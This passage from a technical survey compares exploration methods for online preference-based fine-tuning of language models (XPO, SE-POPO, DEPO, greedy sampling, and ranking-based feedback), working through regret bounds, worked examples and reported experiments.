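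The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains π*. It also assumes that λ|log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds some V_max, which should usually be about the size of the reward range. Write R_max for that range, which is 2B in the notation of earlier sections. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found in T rounds has a shortfall of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) / T ),

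up to a further factor of log T. With a small enough λ, a similar bound holds for reward without the penalty. Finding the exact minimum is still a hard problem, because the optimism term makes the objective non-convex, but developers can run gradient descent on it as they do for DPO.

The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the factor in front, so it scales with e^(4R_max). Xie and colleagues described exponential dependence on the reward range as "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and asked whether any algorithm could avoid it.

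### SE-POPO: replacing the sampler in stages

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to the sampler. Once the current policy is much better than the reference model, its responses win almost every comparison, even if they could still be improved. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, addresses this saturation in two ways.

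First, the bonus concerns win probabilities. Where XPO favours policies that promise a high reward, SE-POPO favours policies that promise to beat the sampler often. It maximises

−L(π) + α E[ σ( λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − λ log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] ) ],

where y comes from π and y′ from the sampler. The log loss already controls errors in win probabilities, so there is no conversion to rewards at this point and no exponential factor. With a fixed sampler, the policy's average chance of beating the sampler falls short of the best response's chance by at most

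ρ = order √( d · log(|R|/δ) / T ),

up to logarithms and a term proportional to λ. Here d is a number of features and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions.

Second, SE-POPO works in stages. The sampler in the first stage is the reference model. After T comparisons in each stage, the learner picks one of that stage's policies at random to be the sampler for the next stage.

To see why this helps, suppose the sampler's response is 8 units worse than the best one. The best response would beat it 99.97 percent of the time, while a response less than one unit better than the sampler's would beat it at most 73 percent of the time. A gap of 27 percentage points is easy to detect. The learner can't use these comparisons to separate the very good responses from the best, but it can use them to find one that is clearly better than the sampler's. The next stage can then find an even better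 response by comparing against that one.

### The preference-to-reward lemma

The proof needs a way to turn a shortfall in win probability into a shortfall in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if r(y) is at most r(y′) + 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where y* is the best response. There are three cases.

1. If y* beats y′ with probability above 4/5, the bracket is at least 4/5 − 3/4 = 1/20, because y beats y′ with probability at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. No shortfall in reward can exceed R_max, so the inequality holds.
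2. If y beats y′ with probability below 9/20, the bracket is again at least 1/20, because y* beats y′ at least half the time.
3. Otherwise, the reward differences between y* and y′ and between y and y′ both lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The slope of the logistic curve is at least 0.149 over that range, so the shortfall in reward is at most seven times the bracket.

The condition r(y) ≤ r(y′) + 1 excludes the saturated case, in which y and y* both beat y′ nearly every time.

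Suppose a stage starts with a sampler response at most m + 1 units below the best, for some m ≥ 1, and ends with a response still more than m units below the best. The new response is then less than one unit better than the old one, so by the lemma its shortfall in win probability is more than 1/(20R_max). Since the average shortfall is at most ρ, this happens with probability at most 20R_max·ρ.

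The reference model's responses are at most R_max units below the best, so about R_max stages bring the sampler to within one unit of it. The chance that some stage fails is at most about 20R_max²·ρ. In the last stage, the lemma turns the remaining shortfall in win probability into reward, while a failure in any earlier stage costs at most R_max. The final suboptimality gap is therefore of order R_max³·ρ. Bringing it below ε takes about d·R_max⁶·log|R|/ε² comparisons per stage, and in total

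d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε², up to logarithms.

One unit per stage is a cautious estimate, because a response that wins 95 percent of its comparisons is already 2.9 units better.

### Where the polynomial bound is smaller

The next table compares R_max⁷ with two exponential factors. The first, e^(R_max), is approximately κ and comes from the earlier argument that used log-loss confidence sets and the ordinary eluder dimension. The second comes from XPO's bound. The table omits constants, other powers of R_max and the differences between d and C.

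| R_max | SE-POPO: R_max⁷ | Eluder argument: e^(R_max) | XPO: e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 7 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 150 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁷ | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 25 | 6.1 × 10⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

SE-POPO's factor, R_max⁷, is smaller than XPO's for every reward range, but it is smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21.5. At that range, the best response would lose to the worst once in two billion comparisons, and human annotators are far less consistent than that. If they pick the wrong response even once in a thousand clear-cut cases, the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit their answers with a reward difference above 6.9. At R_max = 6.9, R_max⁷ is about 750 times e^(R_max). The stronger case for SE-POPO is practical, since it needs only a modified DPO loss, while the earlier algorithm has to search a confidence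 set.

Chen and colleagues' bound also depends on the assumption that each candidate's win probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. Yet they assume Bradley–Terry preferences, under which win probabilities are a logistic function of the reward difference and usually not linear in a small number of features. The two assumptions are easy to reconcile for one prompt with K possible responses. The sampler is fixed during a stage, so only each response's average win rate against it matters, and the proof works with d = K.

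For richer classes, Chen and colleagues replace d with a general coefficient similar to the eluder dimension. They do not bound this coefficient for Bradley–Terry preferences with linear rewards. As explained earlier, the known bound on the ordinary eluder dimension of such preferences grows with κ², so the exponential factor might return through the coefficient.

### Experiments on Llama-3-8B

Computing SE-POPO's full bonus requires sampling new responses from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They drop the term for y, leaving σ(−λ log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]), and prove that this changes the bonus by at most λ/2 times a measure of how far the best policies are from the reference model. The shorter bonus acts much like XPO's, since both lower the probability of the second response. But SE-POPO's effect is strongest when that probability is near its value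 under the reference model and weakens as the policy moves away, while XPO's effect does not weaken.

The experiments compared DPO, XPO and SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for three iterations. In each iteration, the latest model generated two responses to every prompt in a large batch, and a reward model picked the better one before training continued. The runs with the three methods differed only in the bonus.

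| After three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Average reward on held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The model scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2 before this training, so most of the improvement comes from online DPO and a few points come from the bonuses. Chen and colleagues consider results on held-out prompts, judged by the reward model used in training, more informative than public benchmarks. On those prompts, SE-POPO leads XPO by only 0.3 points. Its clearest lead is on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they used to choose the strength of both bonuses. In a similar experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO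 scored 27.3. That difference is smaller than the 3 to 4 points by which, they caution, changing the random seed can move win rates.

Both bonuses made responses about 4 percent longer than DPO's. A policy can lower the probability of the sampler's responses by writing longer ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the term they dropped would have counteracted this. Unlike the length-controlled score, the reward model's win rates do not adjust for length.

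All three methods in these runs drew both responses from the latest model, so the runs don't test replacing the sampler in stages. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues compared samplers by training with ordinary DPO and drawing the second response from either the latest model or the reference model. After two iterations, the average reward was −3.35 with the latest model and −4.09 with the reference model, but the win rates against the starting model were almost equal, at 87.0 and 86.8 percent. After three iterations, the win rates were 91.2 and 89.4 percent.

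The average rewards printed for the third iteration, −2.63 with the latest policy and −0.02 with the reference model, would reverse the conclusion, but they are almost certainly swapped. The main results give −0.02 for DPO after three iterations with both responses from the latest policy, and the discussion of the experiment describes rewards changing little under the reference-model sampler. With the entries swapped back, the latest policy leads by 2.6 units of reward but by less than 2 points in win rate. This fits the theory well, because once a model beats the starting model nine times in ten, comparisons with that model show little of any further improvement.

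The result is consistent with the warning from Xie and colleagues about drawing both responses from the current policy. That warning applies to small λ and policies that have stopped producing varied responses. Here λ was 0.1, and each batch came from a policy that stayed fixed for a whole iteration before being replaced.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The bonuses of XPO and SE-POPO take no account of which pairs people have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this with an algorithm called DEPO. They average a frozen language model's internal representations over each response, compress the result to 512 numbers and take the difference ψ between the two responses. The uncertainty of a pair is then

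b = (a scale factor) × √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where V adds up ψψᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small constant matrix. This is the ellipsoid width for linear rewards from an earlier section. DEPO adds b to the predicted reward difference inside SE-POPO's bonus, which should favour responses unlike those people have already compared.

Its bound for linear rewards, with regret measured in win probabilities, contains a factor that is exponential in the reward scale. SE-POPO was designed to avoid this factor. Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the bound that is meant to be tighter when comparisons are varied, but the term it changes never gets smaller. This version replaces d√T with a term of order √(dT/γ) if ψ has an average squared size of at least γ in every direction. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ψ has length at most 1, so its average squared sizes in the d directions add up to at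 most 1. This means that γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

In experiments with the same base model, reward model and number of iterations as before, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.1 for SE-POPO's bonus, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. Its win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1 percent, against 73.2 for SE-POPO's bonus. Another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with the preferred program in each pair being the one that passed more tests. The share of medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems solved rose from 3.8 percent to 18.8 percent with DEPO, and to between 14.5 and 15.2 percent with the other three methods. All methods ran for the same number of iterations, so these results show that DEPO produced better models by the end of training, but do not measure how many labels it saves.

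It is doubtful whether the uncertainty term explains the gains. To avoid sampling during training, DEPO computes the bonus only on past pairs. The policy cannot change b for those pairs, so b can only rescale each pair's effect on training. Zhang and colleagues set the scale so that b is typically about 0.02, which changes that effect by at most 2 percent. The printed formula also has the opposite sign to SE-POPO's and would raise the probability of the second response. If the code follows the formula, the gains must come mostly from something else, such as the strength of the bonus. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*, question the need for any bonus (see the next section).

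Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison of samplers with DEPO. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave an average reward of 0.21 after three iterations, against −2.63 when one came from the reference model. Their rewards for the reference-model sampler, −4.09 and −2.63, exactly match those of Chen and colleagues once the swapped entry is corrected. The match supports the correction, but it also suggests that these figures may not come from a new experiment.

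### Picking the pair from many samples

Asghari and colleagues explore only through their choice of which responses to compare, and add no exploration bonus to the training objective. From sixteen responses, they choose the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across 100 small networks attached to one reward model.

Measuring disagreement in win probability makes the learner tend to avoid pairs with a clear winner. Suppose half the networks predict a reward difference of 4.6 and the other half predict 6.9. The predictions differ by 2.3 units, but the corresponding win probabilities are 0.990 and 0.999, with a standard deviation of only 0.0045. If half instead predict −0.5 and the other half 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.12, about 27 times larger. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the method gave priority to comparing "positive" with "Neutral" and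 ranked the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." last.

The experiments compared four algorithms on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with up to 200,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt. A larger reward model, trained on human choices, simulated the answer to each comparison using the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Algorithm | Source of the two responses | When the language model changes |
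|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | the latest retrained model | every 25,600 labels |
| Online | two of sixteen from the current model, at random | every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | the most uncertain pair of sixteen from the current model | every 64 labels |

The information-directed algorithm's tenfold saving in labels, described in the previous section, is relative to the offline algorithm. The offline algorithm neither updates its source of responses nor chooses which pairs to compare, so the saving doesn't measure the effect of choosing pairs alone, although the information-directed algorithm also did better than the online one.

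Asghari and colleagues also could not make any method without a separate reward model competitive with their online algorithm. XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO all work without such a model. The online training in that study tended to collapse after a while, until the team added a small positive constant to every training signal. An algorithm that collapses early would gain little from better comparisons later.

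They also project that with a million labels their algorithm would match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. They estimated this by fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rates and extending it. The offline curve extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, so they measured only the tenfold saving.

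## When greedy sampling is enough

XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO all add an exploration bonus to training. A greedy learner uses no bonus. It fits a single model to the answers so far and acts as if that model were correct. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, this can fail badly, as in the earlier example where the greedy learner compared A with itself forever. Wu and colleagues prove that with the penalty, a greedy learner keeps trying every response the reference model can produce, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if regret is measured in penalised reward.

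### The penalised objective

The penalty is the same as in DPO and XPO. Its average over a policy's responses is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref)], so on a prompt x the policy earns

J(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

Let π* be the policy proportional to π_ref · e^(r*/λ), with normalising factor Z. Putting the previous section's formula for the reward, r* = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z, into J gives

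J(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ·KL(π‖π*).

The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly λ·KL(π‖π*).

Papers on this objective usually write η for 1/λ, so a large η means a weak penalty, and they take rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The factor e^(ηr) then lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z. For any candidate reward function r, the best policy π_r therefore satisfies

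e^(−η) ≤ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^η.

With η = 1, the learner can raise or lower a response's probability by at most a factor of 2.7 relative to the reference model. It therefore never stops trying a response altogether, however wrong its reward estimates are.

### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose the learner fits r̂, with error e = r̂ − r*, and plays the best policy for r̂. Move from r* to r̂ in a straight line, and let π_s be the best policy for r* + s·e. Along this line, the first derivative of log Z is η times the average of e under π_s, and the second is η² times its variance. Integrating by parts gives

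shortfall = η ∫₀¹ s·Var_{π_s}(e) ds ≤ (η/2) × (largest variance of e along the line).

The loss is therefore quadratic in the error. The corresponding lemma of Wu and colleagues has η instead of η/2 and the mean squared error instead of the variance. The variance suits comparisons because it stays the same when a constant is added to every estimated reward.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by Δ, and the learner estimates the size of the difference correctly but gets its sign wrong. The learner's shortfall is then Δ·tanh(ηΔ/2). With η = 1, this is 0.005 for Δ = 0.1 and 0.00125 for Δ = 0.05, so halving Δ divides the loss by four. Without the penalty, the learner would always choose the worse response and lose all of Δ, so halving Δ would only halve the loss. With the penalty, a smaller Δ reduces both the probability shifted to the worse response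 and the loss per unit of probability shifted.

### From squared errors to logarithmic regret

The learner in Wu and colleagues' paper draws the first response from its current policy and the second from the reference model. After each comparison, it refits the reward function by maximum likelihood. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a short proof that this is enough.

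1. The shortfall in round t is at most η times the expected squared error in the predicted reward difference, with one response from some π_s and the other from the reference model.
2. Any two policies of this kind differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on every response. The squared error under π_s is therefore at most e^(2η) times the squared error on the pairs from any earlier round, and so at most e^(2η) times the average over all earlier rounds.
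3. With N candidates, the fitted function's expected squared errors over the t − 1 earlier rounds add up to at most a constant times log(NT/δ). Their average is this total divided by t − 1.
4. Adding 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives at most 1 + log T.

The total regret is therefore of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

Increasing T from 10,000 to 100 million rounds multiplies √T by 100 but only doubles log T. For the final policy, halving the shortfall takes about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

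Wu and colleagues' bound has the eluder dimension in place of the log T in this one. Their theorem states the dependence on the penalty as e^η, but the full proof gives ηe^(2η). Both results assume realizability, a finite class (or a covering number in place of its size), and contexts drawn independently from one distribution.

The regret counts only the policy that generates the first response. Regret averaged over both responses would grow in proportion to T, as it does with any fixed source of reference options.

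The proof also shows no benefit from sampling from the learned policy. If both responses came from the reference model, step 2 would need a factor of only e^η. Wu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a fixed dataset that covers the reference model's responses. Samples from the reference model provide enough exploration because the penalty keeps the target policy close to that model.

### What happens when the penalty weakens

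The factor e^(2η) grows quickly with η. The Llama-3-8B experiments in the previous section used λ = 0.1, or η = 10, which makes ηe^(2η) about five billion even if rewards span only one unit. If they span five, the exponent rises from 20 to 100. The theorem therefore cannot explain why online DPO did so well in those experiments without a bonus.

A greedy learner cannot avoid some exponential dependence on η. Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference model gives the good one with probability e^(−η/2). The learner has two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that assigns 0 to both responses. Until the good response appears, every comparison is between two copies of the bad one, which both candidates fit equally well. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of the wrong candidate, its policy stays equal to the reference model.

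| λ | Reference model's chance of the good response | Best penalised policy's chance | Shortfall per round while stuck | Expected comparisons until it appears | ηe^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 2 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 0.49 | 74 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | 11,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.025 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | nearly 1 | 0.50 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10³⁶ |

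The wait grows like e^(η/2), far more slowly than the bound but still exponentially. An optimistic learner would favour the candidate whose reward could be higher. With λ = 0.1, it would offer the good response in the first round with probability 0.993, but the greedy learner needs only about 74 comparisons, so an exploration bonus saves few. The bonus matters much more when the penalty is weak and good responses are extremely rare.

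Wang and colleagues compare the greedy bound, which has a factor of e^(2η) log T, with the optimistic bound, which has the eluder dimension d in its place. The greedy bound is smaller when e^(2η) log T is below d. For ten linear features, d is of order 10 log T, so the greedy bound is smaller when η is below about 1.2. For a single ReLU unit with 20 inputs, d can be in the billions, which makes the optimistic bound useless, while the greedy bound at η = 1 stays small.

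This does not contradict the proof that finding a near-best option for such units can take exponentially many samples. The problem here is easier because the objective hardly rewards finding the best response. If the reference model produces that response once in ten billion tries, the best penalised policy at η = 1 produces it fewer than three times in ten billion. Never finding it lowers the objective by less than one ten-billionth of a unit per round.

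Small simulations fit this account. Wu and colleagues used six options with linear rewards and η = 1, and found that greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as optimism, with slightly higher total regret. This was an easy test for greedy sampling, because at that penalty the policy can hardly leave the reference model. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three contexts, three options and five candidate functions, using scores instead of comparisons as feedback. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism for small and moderate η, but higher regret for large η.

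### Penalised reward is not reward

Low penalised regret doesn't imply low regret in unpenalised reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0. At η = 1, the policy that maximises penalised reward chooses the better response 73 percent of the time. A learner with exact reward estimates would follow this policy and have zero penalised regret, but its average reward per round would be 0.27 lower than if it always gave the better response.

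Weakening the penalty reduces this loss but eventually removes the logarithmic rate. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find where this happens for K options with scores. Penalised regret is of order ηK, up to logarithms, when η is below √(T/K), and of order √(KT) when η is above it. They prove nearly matching lower bounds in both ranges, so no algorithm can do much better. With four options and a million rounds, the change occurs at η = 500.

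The formula Δ·tanh(ηΔ/2) explains the two rates. After t rounds, differences of about √(K/t) are still hard to detect. When ηΔ is small, a mistake of that size adds about ηK/t to the regret, and the sum over rounds is logarithmic. When ηΔ is large, the same mistake adds about √(K/t), which sums to order √(KT). Ji and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus to each estimated reward, and its bounds have no factor of e^(2η).

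A developer may care only about the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures this response's regret in reward alone, without the penalty. Kang proves that if every candidate function scores its best response at least a fixed gap above all others, the greedy learner's total regret stays bounded however long it runs. With this gap, a candidate that ranks the wrong response highest has an excess log loss above some fixed amount per comparison, so the chance that it still fits best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

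The bound may be very large, because that fixed amount is tiny when the reference model rarely produces the response that would expose the error. In the last row of the table, the learner ranks the responses wrongly for hundreds of millions of rounds. The gap condition is also hard to meet with a language model, which can usually word its best answer in several equally good ways. And the measure leaves out the responses that people see during learning, which still come from a randomised policy.

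### When the reward class is wrong

All these results assume that the class contains the true reward function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all contexts and options, of the candidate closest to the true function. The learner receives scores, fits them by least squares and adds a bonus to each estimate. The bonus includes ζ as well as the usual uncertainty term, so the estimates remain optimistic even though no candidate is exactly right. The learner then plays the policy with the highest KL-penalised value under these raised estimates.

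With d for the eluder dimension, its regret is of order

η · [ d · log(NT/δ) + T·ζ² ].

The second term is a loss of about ηζ² per round that does not shrink over time, and it too is quadratic because of the penalty. With ζ = 0.05 and η = 2, a learner that found the closest candidate would lose at most (η/2)ζ² = 0.0025 per round. Without the penalty, it could lose up to 2ζ = 0.1 per round by choosing the option that looks best under that candidate. For decisions over H steps, the two terms become ηH²d and ηH³Tζ², up to logarithms.

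A large ζ still hurts performance. In the earlier example, answers of length 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 0, 1 and 0, and no linear function of length comes closer than ζ = 0.5. If the reference model gives each length equally often, the best linear fit to its responses is flat, so the learner stays at the reference model. At η = 1, it loses 0.12 per round no matter how much data it has.

Hong and colleagues' learner must be given ζ or choose among copies of itself that each assume a different value. Their theorem doesn't cover greedy sampling or comparisons, which they leave to future work. The quadratic loss also applies to a greedy learner, but only after the learner has found a good approximation. A greedy learner fits the pairs it samples, so its errors may be much larger on responses it rarely samples.

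### Preferences that no reward explains

When preferences are cyclic, the learner can look for an equilibrium instead of a highest reward. Two policies play a game in which each tries to beat the other and pays the penalty for leaving the reference model. At the equilibrium both play the same policy π, which satisfies

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^(η·P(a beats π)).

An option's win rate against the policy itself takes the place of its reward. As the penalty disappears, π approaches a von Neumann winner.

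Suppose the reference model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the earlier cycle with win probabilities of 0.6. At η = 1 the equilibrium is about 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11, so c gains slightly because it beats a, the most common option. At η = 50 the equilibrium is about 0.39, 0.19 and 0.42, which is much closer to the von Neumann winner, which gives each option one third.

With general preferences, a policy's shortfall is one half minus its penalised result against the opponent that does best against it. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner fits a preference function by maximum likelihood. It then draws the first response from that function's equilibrium and the second from the reference model. They proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this setting, but it contains a factor of ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η), which is about 8,000 at η = 1. For the same algorithm, Wang and colleagues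 reduce the factor to ηe^η in a bound that depends on the eluder dimension, or to ηe^(3η) log T in one that does not.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor for a particular class of preferences. Each option has a list of d known features φ, and

P(a beats b) = σ( φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) ),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping a and b therefore reverses the sign and turns a win probability p into 1 − p. To reproduce the cycle above, place the three options at equal angles on a circle and let Θ have entries 0.47 and −0.47 off the diagonal. The class also contains linear Bradley–Terry rewards, if one of the features is a constant.

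Let X be the shortfall of the fitted equilibrium π̂, and let ε be the size of the error in the fitted Θ on π̂'s responses. Lee and colleagues prove that X is quadratic in ε for any strongly convex penalty, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

1. X is at most the error in π̂'s predicted win rate against its strongest opponent.
2. Every candidate agrees that π̂ beats itself half the time, so the error is zero when the opponent is π̂. Against another opponent, it is at most of order ε times the distance between the two policies, plus ε².
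3. The penalty makes a distant opponent expensive, so the distance is at most of order √(ηX).

Together these give X ≤ ε√(ηX) + ε², up to constants, and solving for X gives a bound of order (η + 1)ε².

They analyse two algorithms, both of which need a sampler whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Let c be the average squared size of the features under this sampler in the direction where that average is smallest. Since the features have length at most 1, c is at most 1/d.

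Greedy Sampling plays the equilibrium of the current fit and draws the reference option from the sampler. Its regret is of the order of the smaller of ηd⁴(log T)²/c and d²√(T/c), ignoring logarithmic factors in the second. The second bound does not depend on η, so it still holds as the penalty goes to zero.

Explore-Then-Commit draws both options from the sampler for T₀ rounds, fits Θ once, and plays the equilibrium of the estimate afterwards. If Θ has rank at most 2k, the squared error after exploring is of order k/T₀, ignoring the dependence on c. Total regret is then about T₀ + ηkT/T₀, which the best choice of T₀ reduces to about √(ηkT), or √(ηkT)/c² with c included. If the loss were linear in the error instead of quadratic, the same strategy would give regret of order T^(2/3).

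Explore-Then-Commit's bound has a worse rate in T than Greedy Sampling's, but it can still be smaller for hundreds of billions of rounds. This happens, ignoring constants, with ten features, k = 1, η = 1 and c = 1/10.

The factor of 1/c replaces e^(2η) because the sampler now has to provide the variety that Wu and colleagues get from the reference model. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate such a sampler by querying several language models or sampling at different temperatures.

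## What a winner or a ranking adds to a pairwise comparison

Every method so far gets one bit of feedback per round. A person shown several responses could give more by picking the best one or ranking them. The amount of feedback depends on the number of options shown, K, and the number of top places revealed, m, which ranges from 1 (only the winner) to K (the full ranking). The effects of K and m are easiest to separate for a list of n options without features, where the learner cannot generalise from one option to another.

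### Finding a near-best option

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner that offers K options from the list in each round and sees the top m. It must eventually return an option that loses to the best one with probability less than ½ + ε, and it may fail with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.05, the returned option's reward is within 0.2 of the best. Up to logarithms, the number of rounds this takes is of order

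n/ε² if the learner sees only the winner, whatever the size of the set,
n/(mε²) if it sees the top m places in order.

A learner that asks for the best of twenty options therefore learns no faster, apart from constant factors, than one that asks for the better of two. Asking for the top five in order makes learning about five times faster than asking only for the winner.

The lower bounds come from a list in which option 1 beats each of the others with probability ½ + ε, and the others are all equal. For any other option a, imagine a second list that differs only in a's reward, raised so that a beats option 1 with probability ½ + ε. The right answer is now a, so the learner needs about log(1/δ) nats of evidence to tell the two lists apart. Only rounds whose set includes option a provide any of this evidence. In a set of K nearly equal options, a wins about one round in K, and the expected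 evidence per round is at most about 64ε²/K for small ε. A larger set tests more options at once but provides proportionally less evidence about each, so the total over the K options is at most about 64ε² per round for every K. The learner needs about log(1/δ) nats for each of the n − 1 alternatives.

Revealing second place adds as much evidence as revealing the winner. Option a is still unplaced with probability about 1 − 1/K, and it then competes in a set of K − 1 options, so the expected evidence is (1 − 1/K) × 64ε²/(K − 1) = 64ε²/K. The same cancellation happens at every later place, so revealing m places makes the bound on the evidence m times larger and the bound on the number of rounds m times smaller.

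### Turning sets back into pairs

A list of 100 options contains 17 trillion sets of ten, far too many to estimate separately. Saha and Gopalan avoid estimating each set by using rank-breaking, which treats a ranking as a collection of pairwise results. If option a wins against b and c, the learner records that a beat b and that a beat c.

This works because Plackett–Luce satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between two options' chances of winning does not depend on what else is in the set. In the running example, where a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, a wins with probability 0.665 and b with probability 0.245. Of the rounds won by either a or b, a wins a fraction 0.665/0.910 = 0.731, the same as its probability of beating b in a direct comparison.

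Their simplest algorithm, Trace-the-Best, keeps a running champion.

1. It offers the champion together with K − 1 new options, and repeats the same set for (2K/(mε²)) · log(2n/δ) rounds.
2. It finds the option that has done best in these rounds. If that option's share of wins against the champion exceeds ½ + ε/2, it becomes the new champion.
3. It replaces the other options with untested ones and continues until it has tried the whole list.

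The factor K/m in step 1 ensures enough comparisons. Over t rounds, only K options can fill the mt places, so some option must appear in at least mt/K of the revealed rankings. Each appearance provides a comparison with the champion.

For 100 options with ε = δ = 0.05, when each round reveals only the winner, the algorithm takes about 1.3 million rounds with pairs, 730,000 with sets of ten and 660,000 with the whole list. If each round instead ranks the top five in a set of ten, it takes about 146,000. These figures follow the predicted pattern, but the lower bound for winner-only feedback is only about 1,300 rounds, so the theory is much more precise about how the number of rounds scales than about the number itself.

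Large sets can even make learning slightly slower. If every set must contain exactly K options, Saha and Gopalan's best proven bound for winner feedback is of order (n/ε²) · log(K/δ), and they conjecture that the log K term is necessary when δ is not very small. A learner that may also offer smaller sets avoids this term. Their algorithm for this case repeatedly discards the half of each group with the fewest wins.

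The same pattern holds for ranking the whole list. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, allow a ranking to put two options in the wrong order only if their Plackett–Luce weights are within ε of each other. When each round reveals only the winner, this takes on the order of (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) rounds for any K, and seeing the top m places again divides that number by m. The algorithms first find a near-best option, then include it in every later set as a common reference and sort the rest by how they do against it, so even options that never appear together can be compared.

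### How much information each answer carries

Saha and Gopalan also give an informal explanation: naming a winner provides about log K bits, and naming the top m provides about m log K. This explains the factor of m, but most of those bits are noise, so counting them overstates how much a winner reveals. By that count, the winner of 1,024 options would be worth ten pairwise comparisons. When the options are equally good, however, the winner's identity is as unpredictable as possible and yet reveals little about the rewards.

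Fisher information measures what matters here, which is how strongly the probability of the answer responds to small changes in the rewards. The following calculation is our own. If option j wins with probability p_j, the derivative of the log-probability of the answer with respect to j's reward is 1 − p_j when j wins and −p_j when it loses. The average square of this derivative, the information about j's reward, is p_j(1 − p_j). For K equally good options, each p_j is 1/K, and the total over all options is

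K · (1/K) · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − 1/K.

The winner of a pair gives 0.5, the winner of five options gives 0.8, and no set gives more than 1, so even the winner of a very large set is worth at most two pairwise comparisons.

Under Plackett–Luce, the information adds up over the successive places, so a full ranking gives

(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/1) = K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The last column of the table applies this to 100 nearly equal options compared in randomly chosen sets. It gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the standard deviation of the estimated reward difference between two options to 0.1.

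| Answer | Total information | Compared with a pair | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 39,600 |
| Best of 5 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 24,800 |
| Top 2 of 5 | 1.55 | 3.1 | 12,800 |
| Full ranking of 5 | 2.72 | 5.4 | 7,300 |
| Best of 10 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 22,000 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 2,800 |

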